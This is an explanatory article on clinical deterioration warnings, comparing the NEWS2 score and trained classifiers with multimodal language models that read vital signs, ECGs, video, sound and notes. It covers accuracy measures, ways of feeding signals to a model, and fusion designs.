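# Multimodal language models for clinical decision support: combining vital signs, video, sound and text

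## How do hospitals watch for patients getting worse?

Clinical deterioration is the worsening of a hospital patient's condition, which can lead to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Warning signs such as faster breathing, slowly falling blood pressure or confusion often appear about a day before such an event, and staff sometimes miss them, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026). Software that helps staff notice these signs is a form of clinical decision support, which gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to them. Most such software uses only numbers. Multimodal large language models, which also accept images, sound, sensor signals and written notes, are a newer candidate for the job.

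### What staff measure, and where

Vital signs are basic measurements of how the body is working: breathing rate, oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen), blood pressure, pulse, temperature and, usually, level of consciousness. Florence Nightingale urged nurses to make structured observations in the second half of the nineteenth century. British hospitals formalised the practice from the 1950s, according to *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI* (Threlfall, Cong and colleagues, 2025).

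A waveform is a detailed signal that a sensor samples many times a second. The electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The photoplethysmogram (PPG) comes from a clip that shines light through a fingertip and detects each pulse of blood. Bedside monitors calculate pulse rate and oxygen saturation from these traces. Clinical notes are free text in which doctors and nurses record the patient's history, their examination findings, what they suspect and what they plan. Each of these kinds of input is called a modality.

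How much of this material exists for a patient depends on where in the hospital they are. In intensive care, monitors record continuously and a nurse is usually nearby. On an ordinary ward, a nurse takes readings at intervals. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) examined nine months of admissions to the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Birmingham, where only 80 of the 1,269 beds are for intensive care. Staff outside intensive care took an average of 4.5 sets of observations per patient per day, so more than five hours typically passed between sets. The hospital's emergency department sees more than 300 people a day, most of whom arrive without a diagnosis.

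### Threshold alarms and early warning scores

The oldest automatic method is the threshold alarm. Staff set a limit for one signal, such as an oxygen saturation of 90% or a pulse of 130, and the monitor sounds when a reading crosses it. The method needs no training data, works around the clock, and makes the reason for each alarm clear. However, a loose clip or a restless patient can cause a false alarm, and the method may miss a patient whose signs are all somewhat abnormal because no single reading crosses its limit.

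Early warning scores deal with that last problem by adding up small abnormalities. Hospitals have used them since the 1990s, and for years each had its own version. The one that matters most in Britain is NEWS2, which the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out, and which NHS England requires in acute hospitals and ambulance services. A nurse measures six things and notes whether the patient is on extra oxygen. Each measurement earns 0 to 3 points depending on how far it lies from normal, and extra oxygen adds 2. Take a patient with a fever and a fast pulse:

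| Measurement | Reading | Band on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | Room air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 a minute | 111–130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.5 °C | 38.1–39.0 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

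The Royal College of Physicians recommends that a registered nurse assess patients with a total of 1 to 4. Patients with a total of 5 or 6, or a 3 on any single measurement, should have an urgent review by a clinician competent in acute illness, usually a ward doctor. Those with a total of 7 or more should have an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, and usually move to a higher-dependency area. None of this patient's readings is extreme, and a monitor with the limits given above would not have sounded an alarm. The bands are also coarse. If the patient's pulse were 110 instead of 112, the total would be 6, and a ward doctor would come instead of the critical care team.

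The college chose measurements that nurses already took, so that every hospital could use the same score. The score is not meant for children under 16 or pregnant women, and the college warns that it may mislead in patients with spinal cord injury. The college also tells staff that their own concern about a patient overrides a low total. The 2017 revision, NEWS2, added a separate saturation scale for patients who retain carbon dioxide, most of whom have chronic lung disease. Doctors deliberately keep these patients' saturation at 88–92% because too much oxygen harms them. Under the original score, such a patient on extra oxygen could score 5 points while on target, and staff could lower the score by giving more oxygen.

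NEWS2 also counts extra oxygen only as yes or no, so a patient whose need for it climbs steeply may gain no further points. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Royal College of Physicians therefore advised staff to escalate care after any increase in oxygen, whatever the score (*The National Early Warning Score*). NEWS2 also has no item for age, for what is normal in the particular patient, or for whether the readings are getting better or worse. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025) found 12 studies that had changed the score to fill such gaps, and in 11 of them the change improved prediction of at least one outcome. These results may overstate the benefit, because, as Riccalton and colleagues warn, modellers can try variables until something works and then publish only that. None of the 12 studies measured whether patients did better.

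### Trained classifiers

Developers of a classifier fit its weights to patient data instead of having a committee choose them. They gather the records of past patients, mark which patients went on to have a defined event, and use a statistical procedure to find the combination of inputs that best separates those patients from the rest. The formula then runs on new patients, and staff receive an alert when its output passes a chosen level. Some classifiers are designed to detect general deterioration and others a single condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

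Joshi and colleagues built a risk model at the Royal Albert Edward Infirmary in Wigan, England, from about 38,000 admissions. For each vital sign they used the current value and, where it made clinical sense, the minimum, maximum and trend over the previous 12 hours. They added blood tests, frailty and the NEWS2 score itself. The model uses survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time, and it updates the risk figure whenever a nurse enters new observations. Logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, three standard ways of training a classifier, all performed worse than NEWS2 alone on the hospital's data, so training on past patients does not guarantee an improvement over adding up seven scores.

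### How to tell whether a warning is any good

Several measures recur throughout this field, and they answer different questions.

- Sensitivity (also "recall") is the share of true events that a system flags.
- Specificity is the share of non-events for which it correctly stays quiet.
- Positive predictive value, or PPV (also "precision"), is the share of alerts that are correct. Its inverse is the number needed to evaluate: how many alerts staff must attend for each real event.
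- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a system ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. If a system gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the event.

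NEWS appears to predict death within 24 hours well. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21 systematic reviews, reports an AUROC of 0.88 for this outcome among emergency department patients. The AUROC falls to 0.77 for death at any time during the hospital stay, and to roughly 0.70–0.75 for admission to intensive care or death.

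NEWS2 gives points rather than probabilities, so calibration hardly applies to it, and the risk at a given score has to be estimated from data. The Royal College of Physicians' report describes 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis. Among those with a first score of 0–4, 5.5% died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those with 5–6, 13.3% of those with 7–8 and 27.6% of those with 9 or more. Mortality rose with the score, but a score of 7 would mean a different risk in a different group of patients.

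### Why most alerts are false

PPV depends on something that sensitivity, specificity and AUROC all leave out, namely how common the event is. Threlfall and colleagues report how NEWS2 performs at 5 points when the event is a cardiac arrest, a death or an unplanned move to critical care in the next 24 hours: sensitivity is 72%, specificity is 86%, and staff must assess 8.2 patients for each real event. Those three numbers fix the event rate. If *p* is the share of observations that an event follows, true alerts make up 0.72 × *p* of all observations and false alerts 0.14 × (1 − *p*). With 8.2 alerts per event, there are 7.2 false alerts for each true one:

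0.14 × (1 − *p*) = 7.2 × 0.72 × *p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.026.

In 1,000 observations, about 26 precede an event. NEWS2 catches 19 of them and misses 7. It also raises 136 alerts among the 974 observations that no event follows. Seven in eight alerts are therefore false, even though NEWS2 correctly raises no alert for 86% of those 974 observations.

Threlfall and colleagues take these figures from a review protocol, but the figures most probably come from a 2023 study by Clarke and colleagues, which Riccalton and colleagues list among their 12. That study covered 3,704 inpatients with COVID-19 or influenza. People with a serious lung infection deteriorate far more often than the average inpatient, so the calculation above makes the score look better than it is.

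Pankhurst and colleagues studied a whole hospital. They took each patient's first NEWS2 score of each day, excluded patients for whom doctors had decided against resuscitation, and counted deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions over the next 24 hours. An event followed 0.22% of those scores. A threshold of 5 points or more caught 46% of events, and staff would have had to assess 52 patients for each event caught. Per 1,000 scores, that is about 53 alerts, one of them correct, and about one missed event.

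*The predictive power of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (Thoren, Joelsson-Alm and colleagues, 2022) covers patients who were already being assessed by a rapid response team, which handles emergencies on hospital wards. *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests* covers people for whom a health professional had requested an ambulance. Every row of the table uses the 5-point threshold. The event rates are calculated from the published figures, except in the Birmingham row.

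| Patients | Events per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital, first score of the day (Pankhurst and colleagues) | 2 | 46% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Ambulance requests, death within a day (*Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests*) | 5 | 62% | 76% | 1.4% |
| Probably COVID-19 or influenza inpatients (Threlfall and colleagues) | 26 | 72% | 86% | 12% |
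| Already under a rapid response team (Thoren and colleagues) | 406 | 92% | 16% | 43% |

In the last row, the score barely discriminates, since it flags 84% of the patients who will be fine, yet its PPV is by far the highest. A PPV therefore means little without the event rate. At the Birmingham event rate, a replacement with the same 46% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.9% for half its alerts to be right.

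A warning score's measured accuracy also depends on which scores researchers count. When Pankhurst and colleagues used every score instead of only the first of each day, the AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Nurses measure sick patients more often, on average nine times in the 24 hours before an event, so the full set includes many repeat scores from patients whom staff already knew to be ill. The 0.78 is the better guide to how well the score finds patients nobody is worried about yet.

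### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue (or alert fatigue) is staff's tendency to discount alerts or respond late after too many have been false. Joshi and colleagues describe a typical cause, in which a patient whose breathing rate is always high triggers the score at every round of observations without getting worse. Repeated checks also wake and frighten patients.

Pankhurst and colleagues found that, when they counted all scores, a NEWS2 threshold of 5 points would produce 37.6 alerts per 100 patients per day, and about one patient in eight would trigger at least one. If each response took an hour, a hospital would need 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 beds to answer them all. Loosening the threshold to catch more events roughly doubled the number of alerts for each extra ten percentage points of sensitivity.

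A classifier may be more precise than NEWS2. In the Wigan study, 60% of the model's red alerts were correct, compared with 16% of NEWS2 alerts at a score of 7 or above, and the team reported comparable sensitivity. Some of that gap exists because the developers set the red threshold high to maximise precision. On validation data, a much lower threshold performed about the same as NEWS2. Their scoring rule also did not penalise the model for failing to alert 12 to 24 hours before an event, although they applied the same rule to NEWS2. The main test period included 2,625 patients, fewer than 90 of whom deteriorated, and all came from the hospital that supplied the training data. The result is promising, and performance held up over the following eight months. However, NEWS2's precision at the same threshold was 4% in Birmingham, where the definitions and counting were different, so the Wigan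 precision figures will not apply unchanged to another hospital.

### Do the scores help patients?

There is little evidence that early warning scores help prevent the events they predict. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, gathered 20 studies that compared care with and without the score. They pooled the 11 that had usable data on deaths and found that the odds of dying were about a fifth lower where hospitals used NEWS (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94). They rate the certainty of this as low. When they excluded studies available only as conference abstracts, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.78 to 1.07), which is compatible with no effect.

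Seventeen of the 20 studies compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score, so other changes during that time could explain any improvement. Many also compared different seasons. The only randomised trial, in Belgium with nearly 70,000 patients, found no difference in deaths. The largest study covered 13 million patients in England and found an odds ratio of 1.00, but its comparison hospitals were using other early warning scores, so it is weak evidence about whether using a score is better than using none. No study found harm. Threlfall and colleagues, like Plummer, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Predictive Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score 2*, treat the reduction in mortality as established, which is too confident given Scott and colleagues' evidence.

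The most likely explanation for the weak effect is that staff often do not follow the escalation rules after an alert, whether because of fear, hierarchy or lack of confidence. Scott and colleagues found larger reductions in deaths where hospitals had introduced the score as part of a package, often with a set protocol for calling the rapid response team. A better predictor of any kind would face the same problem.

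### What a large language model is

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of the numbers, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. To predict well how a sentence about a falling blood pressure and a rising lactate continues, the network has to capture a fair amount of medicine. Further training on examples of good answers makes it follow instructions. The model produces its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the answer is true. Unlike a classifier, which outputs a number for one event that its developers chose in advance, a language model can take any question in ordinary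 words and reply in prose, with reasons.

A multimodal large language model accepts other kinds of input besides text. An additional network called an encoder turns a picture, a sound recording or a stretch of ECG into vectors (lists of numbers), which the language model processes alongside the words. A doctor could in principle supply the seven readings from the table above, a photograph of a rash, a recording of the patient's breathing and the morning's notes, and ask what has changed since yesterday and what might explain it. As with NEWS2, testing would be needed to show whether the answer is trustworthy.

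### What the older methods leave out

NEWS2 deliberately leaves out pain, urine output and existing illnesses so that the chart works everywhere. Joshi and colleagues wanted to include diagnoses and existing illnesses in their model but could not extract them reliably, because during the stay this information is often recorded only in the free text of ward-round notes.

NEWS2 includes almost nothing about how a patient looks or sounds. A nurse at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating, or is using the neck muscles to breathe, and can hear a wheeze or newly slurred speech. Only the consciousness item, where new confusion scores 3, depends on looking at and talking to the patient. Anything else a nurse notices can count only as a general concern that overrides the total score.

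Scores also leave out context. A pulse of 112 is less worrying in a patient who has just walked back from the bathroom than in one who takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. In Birmingham, doctors had already decided against attempting resuscitation for 943 of the 1,076 patients who died outside intensive care. Such patients get the same score as anyone else with the same readings. The Royal College of Physicians asks teams who decide that scoring is no longer appropriate, for example at the end of life, to discuss the decision with the patient or family and record it in the notes.

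## How can a language model take in a heart trace, a video or a sound?

A standard hospital ECG records the heart from 12 angles, called leads, for 10 seconds. At 500 samples a second per lead, that makes 60,000 numbers, while a set of NEWS2 observations has seven entries. A language model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. The computation required also grows faster than the number of tokens, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones.

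*OpenTSLM* (2026), which describes a family of language models that accept medical signals, shows how quickly an ECG fills a model's context window. A 10-second, 12-lead trace, sampled only 100 times a second and written out as digits, came to about 80,000 tokens, and training on it needed more than 100 GB of graphics memory. At 500 samples a second, the same trace would need about 400,000 tokens, but the small language models in the study could accept at most 32,000 or 128,000.

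Developers can feed a signal to a language model in five ways. They can write it as text, draw it as a picture, or use an encoder to turn it into vectors that sit among the word tokens. They can also use a mechanism called cross-attention, which lets the model draw on the signal as it processes the word tokens, or run a specialist program on the signal and pass the output to the model.

### Writing the signal as text

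Text works well for readings that a nurse takes every few hours. "Pulse 112, breathing rate 22" takes up only a handful of tokens, and a language model's training text contains many phrases like it. UCLA's *AI model converts hospital records into text for better emergency care decisions* describes MEME, a system that turns whole hospital records into text. On more than 1.3 million emergency visits, MEME outperformed conventional machine learning and models built specially for health records. It did better when it handled lab results, diagnoses and medications as separate streams than when it merged them.

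Longer records need condensing. In *LLM4EHR*, Li, Capstick and colleagues (2026) reduce each five-hour window of intensive care measurements to a mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and count, and write these out in words. In *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?*, a language model writes a short summary of each patient's irregular readings, and a second model turns the summary into a vector. The aim is to let one hospital build a predictor that another can use with little retraining.

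Summary statistics lose the order of events. A pulse that climbs steadily from 70 to 90 and one that falls steadily from 90 to 70 have the same mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and count. Adding a slope would distinguish them, but no short list of statistics describes the shape of a heartbeat.

Writing out every value keeps the order, but language models handle long runs of digits badly. In *OpenTSLM*, many of the small open models given raw values repeated the prompt or began counting upwards. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) helped when the signal was short.

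### Drawing the signal as a picture

Many language models already accept images, so a hospital can plot a signal and give the model the plot. Tölle, Scharaf and colleagues (2026) drew most of an intensive care record this way in *Visual prompt engineering for multimodal and irregularly sampled medical data*. Each of 36 measurements has its own square in a grid, where a line in its own colour shows the first 48 hours. A star marks every real reading, red lines mark the normal range, and the square stays blank if nobody took the measurement. Drugs appear as lines of cumulative dose. Image networks already trained on ordinary photographs process the pictures, and a text model processes details such as age and X-ray reports. The system is a classifier that outputs a probability, but the study still tests whether a picture can replace a table of numbers.

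The results are mixed. From the measurements alone, the picture method predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.791 and 0.812 for two earlier methods that processed the measurements as numbers. For deterioration within 24 hours, it scored 0.670, while the same two methods scored 0.703 and 0.748. Only 81 patients in the test set deteriorated, so the second comparison is less certain.

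Drawing an ECG as a picture loses fine detail. Tölle and colleagues used images 384 pixels wide and cut each ECG to 5 seconds to fit, so each column of pixels covers at least 13 milliseconds. The QRS complex, the tall spike that appears as the heart's main chambers contract, normally lasts less than 120 milliseconds, so it spans at most about nine columns. If it widened by 10 milliseconds, the picture might not change.

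Guo, Jin and colleagues turned notes, scans, vital signs and 10-second ECGs from 74,829 intensive care stays into images, according to Yesil Science's *AI turns ICU medical records into simple images* (2026). A single image network with fixed weights compresses the images into one vector of 1,024 numbers. The system predicted death within 48 hours with an AUROC of 0.852 and kidney injury with 0.699. With only 1% of the pixel area, the 48-hour mortality prediction retained 98.9% of its performance. Using fewer pixels saves computing power, but small print and the shape of a heartbeat are unlikely to remain visible, so the prediction probably depends on coarse features of the record. The team reported 0.040 to 0.109 false alerts per patient per day, which means little without the matching sensitivity. All the data came from one database.

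General-purpose models do poorly with ECG images. In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,381 ECGs and scored their diagnoses out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.4 and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 31.5, while PULSE, a much smaller model trained on more than a million ECG image-text pairs, scored 66.1. PULSE also reads ECGs as images, so the image format cannot explain most of the general models' errors, which probably come from a lack of training on ECGs.

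### Inserting the signal among the words

An encoder avoids both digits and pixels. In the simpler of the two designs in *OpenTSLM*, the process starts by cutting the signal into patches:

N = L / p

Here L is the number of samples in the signal, p is the number of samples in a patch, and N is the number of patches. An ECG lead sampled 100 times a second for 10 seconds has L = 1,000. If p were 50, N would be 20, and all 12 leads would give 240 patches instead of 80,000 text tokens.

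A layer of trained weights then turns each patch into a vector and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position in the sequence. A small transformer, the type of network that language models use, lets the patches exchange information, so that each vector also reflects its neighbours. Finally, a projection network converts every vector to the length that the language model uses for words:

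Z = MLP(TransformerEncoder(E))

E is the list of N patch vectors, MLP is the projection network, and Z is the list of N converted vectors. The system places Z in the prompt between ordinary words, for example after an instruction and before a question, a technique called soft prompting. Training adjusts the encoder, the projection network and some small added layers in the language model so that the model predicts the words of the correct answer. The encoder therefore learns whatever helps the model produce the right text, without being given a definition of a heartbeat.

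*Large language models in medical time series analysis* (Han, Beyan and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways to make tokens from a signal, such as patches for each channel or a fixed vocabulary of waveform units. Developers can also combine methods. Jin and colleagues, for example, give their model each ECG both as a picture and as encoder vectors, with a separate projection for each form.

Signals come in different units and ranges, so the encoder first rescales each one to lie between −1 and 1. This erases the original scale. Pulse readings of 60, 65 and 70 become −1, 0 and 1, and so do readings of 120, 130 and 140, although the first patient is fine and the second may be very ill. *OpenTSLM* restores the missing information by adding a sentence that gives the type of signal, its length, its sampling rate, and its original mean and standard deviation. In this example the means are 65 and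 130 and the standard deviations are about 4 and 8, which is enough to recover the original readings. The language model still has to learn to combine a number in the text with a shape in the vectors, and *OpenTSLM* acknowledges that this may not be the best solution. A model can also answer some questions from the added sentence alone, without using the signal.

Compressing a signal into patches can lose detail. In *ECG-Agent*, Chung, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue that encoders often lose the detail needed to measure the intervals between waves. Some systems also shorten the recording. *ECG-LLM* (2026) describes a model that receives only the middle 5 seconds of each ECG, so it would miss an abnormal beat in the first or last 2 seconds. Long recordings are also a problem because every patch takes up space in the context window. With five signals of 10,000 samples each, training one small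 language model in the *OpenTSLM* study took about 165 GB of memory.

### Letting the words query the signal

The second *OpenTSLM* design keeps the signal out of the context window. It borrows from Flamingo, a 2022 model that combined images with text. One component compresses the N patch vectors into a fixed number of vectors, however long the recording is. The developers then add new layers between some of the language model's existing ones. Each new layer computes:

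x′ = x + γ · softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

with Q = xW_Q, K = ZW_K and V = ZW_V.

- x is a table with one row for each text token, which holds the model's current vector for that token. x′ is the updated table.
- Z is the table of compressed signal vectors.
- W_Q, W_K and W_V are matrices of trained weights. They produce a query for each text token (Q), and a key (K) and some content (V) for each signal vector.
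- QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, stops the scores growing with the length of the vectors.
- Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
- γ is a trained number that sets how strongly the signal affects the text.

The model adds a weighted average of the signal's content to each text token's vector. A token in a question about heart rate can draw on different parts of the trace from a token in a question about the last few beats. If γ were 0, the text would pass through unchanged. Training does not change the language model's own weights, which protects the knowledge it already has.

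With cross-attention, memory use hardly changes with the length of the signal. A language model of one billion weights took 20 to 21 GB whether the input was one series of 10 samples or five series of 10,000. Soft prompting uses less memory for short signals, taking 2.6 GB for the shortest input, but it ran out of memory on the longest. However, a fixed number of vectors holds less detail per second as the recording gets longer. The encoder also processes one lead at a time, so the language model has to infer any relationship between leads.

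The table compares these approaches on three tasks from *OpenTSLM*, using the best fine-tuned model of each kind. The scores are macro-F1, out of 100. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV for one category, and macro-F1 averages it over all categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Task | Numbers per example | Digits as text | Picture | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, from a movement sensor | 384 | 60.44 | 44.01 | 65.44 |
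| Sleep stage, from one channel of brain activity | 3,000 | 9.05 | 18.56 | 69.88 |
| Questions about a 12-lead ECG | 12,000 | Out of memory | 26.17 | 40.25 |

The gap in sleep staging is so large mainly because the text version was right only 24% of the time, while answering "awake" for every segment would have been right 45%. In activity recognition, where the text version worked, the encoder beat it by only 5 points. Encoders therefore seem to matter most when signals are long. The scores in the picture column come from a larger language model than the others, so they are not strictly comparable.

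The quality of the encoder also matters. Replacing the team's own encoder with Chronos-2, an Amazon model already trained to forecast many kinds of time series, raised the same one-billion-weight language model's scores from 49.33 to 64.57 on sleep and from 34.62 to 41.92 on ECG questions.

Five cardiologists then reviewed 84 of the best model's ECG answers. They approved of how it used the patient's background in 85.1% of their assessments, but of how it identified ECG features in only 65.5% and how it reasoned from those features to the answer in 62.5%. The model received the background as text but had to get the ECG features through the encoder.

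### Calling a specialist tool

A text-only language model can also work with an ECG without receiving the trace itself. Chung and colleagues trained such models to choose between three tools: a classifier that names the rhythm or diagnosis, a program called NeuroKit2 that measures intervals, and a tool that marks the part of the trace that most influenced the classifier. If a user asks about heart rate, the model writes a short plan, calls NeuroKit2 and puts the result into a sentence.

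On 12-lead ECGs, the answers scored 3.44 out of 5 for accuracy with a language model of one billion weights and 3.54 with one of 32 billion. Accuracy depends more on the tools than on the language model's size, so a model small enough for a phone does nearly as well. GEM, a model with seven billion weights that receives both the signal and a picture, scored 2.48. Part of this gap arises because the team trained its own models on conversations of the same kind as the test but did not retrain GEM. Another language model scored the answers, and its accuracy scores agreed fairly well with a human's (rank correlation 0.70).

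With this approach, the language model receives only what the tool reports, so it gets no information about a rare condition that a classifier leaves off its list of diagnoses. The model can also misstate what it receives. On 12-lead ECGs, 11% to 15% of replies did not match the tool's output.

Measurement tools make errors too. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (2026) describes an agent that uses a measurement tool to check statements about ECGs, and some of its errors came from measurements that fell just past a strict limit. If a tool reports a QRS of 121 milliseconds when the true figure is 119, it turns a normal finding into an abnormal one. A language model that receives only the word "abnormal" has no information about how close the measurement was to the limit.

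### Video and sound

A camera takes about 30 pictures, or frames, a second. An image encoder typically turns each frame into a few hundred tokens. At 250 tokens a frame, one minute of video would need 450,000 tokens. Systems therefore sample the frames, often at one a second, which reduces the total to 15,000 tokens.

Sampling video frames hides fast movement and can distort slow movement. To measure a repeating movement, a system needs more than two frames per cycle. The patient in the NEWS2 example breathed 22 times a minute, or once every 2.7 seconds, so one frame a second is barely enough. With one frame every two seconds, the chest would appear to rise and fall only 8 times a minute, so fast breathing would look slow. A limb that jerks exactly three times a second during a seizure would look still at one frame a second.

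Sound has even more samples. A 10-second recording at 16,000 samples a second contains 160,000 numbers. Most systems convert the recording into a spectrogram, a picture that shows time from left to right, pitch from bottom to top and loudness as brightness. The software cuts the sound into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds, calculates how much energy each window has at each pitch, and places the results side by side. A wheeze appears as a bright horizontal band, and a crackle in the lungs as a thin vertical line. An encoder then turns the picture into vectors.

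A 25-millisecond window can only separate pitches that are at least about 40 hertz apart. A longer window can separate closer pitches but blurs short sounds, and a crackle usually lasts less than 20 milliseconds. Developers often take their window settings from speech recognition, so the settings may suit voices better than lungs. Another option is to call a speech recogniser as a tool and give the language model only the words, but a transcript usually loses the slurring or breathlessness that a nurse would notice.

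### Putting the streams on one clock

A monitor produces hundreds of samples a second, a nurse takes a few sets of readings a day, and a doctor may write a note hours after the events it describes. To relate these streams, a system has to place them on a common timeline.

The usual method is to divide time into bins. Li and colleagues sorted measurements and treatments, such as drugs, infusions and oxygen settings, into bins by hours since admission to intensive care. They chose five-hour bins because many one-hour bins contained no treatments, while very wide bins would have blurred the order of events. A language model turns the treatments in each bin into a vector, and a separate encoder does the same for the measurements. Training then pulls together the two vectors from the same bin and pushes apart those from different bins, with a correction for bins in which the patient received similar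 treatment.

After this training, the system recognised 25 kinds of diagnosis with an average AUROC of 0.844. An earlier method, which matched each patient's measurements as a whole to the clinical notes, scored 0.822. A five-hour bin is too coarse for an urgent alarm because a stable patient can become critically ill within that time.

Li and colleagues filled empty bins with the patient's last measurement, or with the average for all patients if there was no earlier measurement. An old blood result then looks like a new one, and a patient who was never tested appears to have an average result. Tölle and colleagues avoid this by plotting each reading at its true time and leaving unmeasured squares blank.

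Developers also have to record when information became available, which may be later than the event. Suppose a doctor writes at 18:00 about a collapse at 14:00. If the system files the note under 14:00, a model that predicts collapses receives the answer in advance. Li and colleagues left notes out because of such delays. There may also be little text to use early in a stay. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, found that radiology reports were the only usable text from the first six hours of intensive care, and that 19.6% of stays had one.

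Video and waveforms need to be aligned to within seconds. If a patient pulls off the finger clip, the oxygen reading drops, and a camera may record the hand movement that explains it. But if the two devices' clocks differ by a minute, the drop and the movement will appear unrelated.

### How medical knowledge gets in

A heart trace does not contain the medical facts that connect a long interval to a diagnosis. The language model learns most of these facts from the text it was first trained on. That text includes both old and new documents, and those from before 2017, for example, describe the original NEWS rather than NEWS2.

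Developers add more specific knowledge through training examples. *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) describes ECG-LM, whose developers used medical guidelines to create artificial pairs of text and ECGs because real pairs were scarce.

*OpenTSLM* gave GPT-4o a plot and the correct answer and asked it to explain how the plot led to that answer. GPT-4o scored poorly on the same kinds of plot without the answer, so its explanations may reflect the answer more than the trace. The instructions also told it never to express uncertainty, which is a poor way to train a medical model. In one published example, the trained model describes the duration of the P wave, the small bump before the main spike, as normal. It then answers "none" although "within the normal range" is an option, and the answer key marks "none" as correct.

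Jin and colleagues built a reading protocol into their training examples. A fixed program measured each ECG, including its rate, intervals and wave heights. The team combined these measurements with a step-by-step method from a textbook chapter, which starts with rate and rhythm and ends with the signs of abnormal blood salts. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 then wrote 30,000 worked interpretations in that format. A second stage of training rewarded their own model for correct diagnoses and for including key phrases from the reference interpretation, but did not check its wording directly against the trace.

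The finished model scored 80.3 for diagnosis, against 74.7 for GEM, whose training text came from a language model without such a protocol. The reward stage added only about one point. DeepSeek also graded the answers, which may favour a model trained on text it wrote. However, four cardiologists who rated 100 cases also preferred the new model, giving it 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy and GEM 3.89. The protocol may not explain the whole difference, because the two models also combine picture and signal differently.

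Software can also give the model knowledge at the time of use by searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to the prompt, which is called retrieval. *HeartAgent* (2026) describes a cardiology system that searches medical references, the web and past cases, and combines the results with measurements from NeuroKit2 and findings from image models. A hospital can replace an outdated guideline in the collection without retraining the model, and a clinician can check the retrieved passage. *ECG-LLM* leaves retrieval out, because it can shift the interpretation from the model to the search system, and the study aimed to measure how much the model could get from the ECG alone.

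The simplest method is to write the rules into the prompt. The NEWS2 chart and its escalation rules would fit on a page or two, and staff could read and edit them. The model may still apply a rule wrongly, so an ordinary program should add up the score. Mayo Clinic is testing a system of this kind on live data, according to its own study listing. A language model summarises each patient's condition using fixed written criteria, and the researchers are assessing whether the summaries are accurate, useful and easy to work with.

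## Does adding more signals improve predictions?

A multimodal language model may outperform NEWS2 because it has more data, because it has a language model's medical knowledge, or both. Classifiers that combine signals without a language model help separate these explanations, since they show how much the extra data alone improve predictions. Most studies start with a patient's routine records (vital signs, blood tests and details such as age) and add a signal such as an ECG.

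### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Fusion means combining several modalities in one prediction. *MoE-Health* (2025), which describes a system for predicting hospital outcomes, lists three standard types of fusion that differ in when they combine the modalities.

Early fusion joins the inputs before any network processes them. Developers might put the 60,000 voltages from a 12-lead ECG and 800 values from the records into one list and train a single network on it. The network could in principle find any relationship between the two, but it would receive 75 voltages for every value from the records.

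Late fusion trains a separate model on each modality and combines only their outputs. If a records model gives a risk of 10%, an ECG model gives 30%, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the combined risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. Either model can still work if the other's input is missing. But the combining step receives only the two probabilities, so it cannot account for a fast pulse on the ECG being more worrying in a patient whose records list a beta-blocker.

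Intermediate fusion, also called joint fusion, gives each modality its own encoder, joins the resulting vectors and trains a shared final stage on them. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026) describes the dominant design for hospital records as separate encoders followed by a fusion step. The simplest ways to join the vectors are placing them end to end (concatenation) and averaging them. Bilinear fusion multiplies entries of one vector by entries of another, so the final stage can respond to particular combinations of their values.

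A gate lets the balance vary between patients. Lu and Nemati (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction*, use one to combine a records vector, h_e, with a chest X-ray vector, h_c:

g = σ(W[h_e; h_c] + b)

h = (1 − g)h_e + g·h_c

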